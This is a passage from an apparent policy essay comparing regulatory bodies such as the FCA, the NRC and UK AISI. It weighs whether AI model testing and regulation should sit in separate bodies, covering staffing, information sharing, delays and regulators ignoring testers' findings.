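| **FCA committee** | The investigators' file, which the company also sees | Mostly outside members for contested fines; managers for urgent orders | Urgent orders and settlements bypass the committee |
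| **Nuclear advisers and boards** | Published advice; evidence in a hearing | Boards on disputed issues, subject to the commissioners | The agency's leaders control staff and money |
| **US workplace safety** | Research from NIOSH; contested cases from OSHA | The regulator, then a separate commission | Slow use of research; backlogs; empty seats |
| **Business committee's plan** | Technical evidence from UK AISI | A new regulator, within limits that ministers set | Unclear who can demand models and who sees the results |
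| **Human rights committee's plan** | UK AISI's test results | One regulator for all AI | Two bodies test the same models |
| **FRONTIER Act verifiers** | Assessment reports; a referral within 72 hours | Commerce Secretary | The developer chooses who checks it |
| **FINRA-style body** | Models, up to 30 days before release | The body, though a final block probably needs an official | A few companies pay for it |

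The first expense of separating the functions is staff. The FCA has about 5,000 employees and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission nearly 3,000, so either has enough people to keep some of them off a case. UK AISI and the EU's evaluation unit are much smaller. A new British regulator that wanted even 30 engineers able to question UK AISI's results would compete with the institute for recruits and would probably hire some of its staff. An internal committee would need far fewer engineers.

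A regulator can limit duplicated testing by repeating only the finding that would justify an order. This would still catch some mistakes and would be much quicker than repeating all of UK AISI's work, which would double the delay and annoy developers for little gain. The regulator therefore needs enough engineers to reproduce one attack, and can leave the rest of the testing to the institute.

British regulators usually need a statutory power to pass on confidential material, and FCA staff commit a crime if they disclose it without one. If UK AISI and the regulator are separate bodies, an AI Act would have to let them share information, and the main design decision is how much. If UK AISI passes on everything, developers will treat it as the regulator's laboratory, and separating the two will have done little to make developers more candid. If it passes on only what developers agree to share,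 the regulator will miss the worst cases. NASA's reporting scheme for pilots, whose confidentiality does not cover accidents or crimes, offers a workable compromise. An AI Act could likewise require UK AISI to refer any finding above a stated level of danger within a few days and let it keep the rest confidential, so that developers would know in advance what it had to pass on.

Handing a case to another body also takes time, especially if that body has other priorities. A tester who works in the same building as the decision-maker can explain a worrying result in an afternoon. A separate regulator will ask for a written file, raise questions about it, and may doubt results it did not produce. If the model is already on sale, the danger continues during each of those steps. Combining the functions is clearly better here, and a provisional order that lapses unless a separate decision-maker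 confirms it would keep most of the speed.

A combined body saves on all of these, but separating its functions internally protects against only some of its dangers. Separation can keep the engineer who found a flaw out of the decision, but it cannot make a developer feel safe confiding in one half of an organisation that may prosecute it through the other. Nor does it protect the testers from a minister or president who controls the director of both halves. In the Yucca Mountain case, the chairman of the judges' own agency stopped the work.

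If one body tests AI models and another regulates them, the regulator can leave the tester's warnings unanswered. The same can happen inside a combined body, where it is harder to see. A developer can challenge an order in court, but usually nobody can challenge a decision to ignore a finding. The FAA has 90 days to answer accident investigators' recommendations. An AI regulator would need a deadline of a few days and a duty to publish its reply once disclosure was safe.
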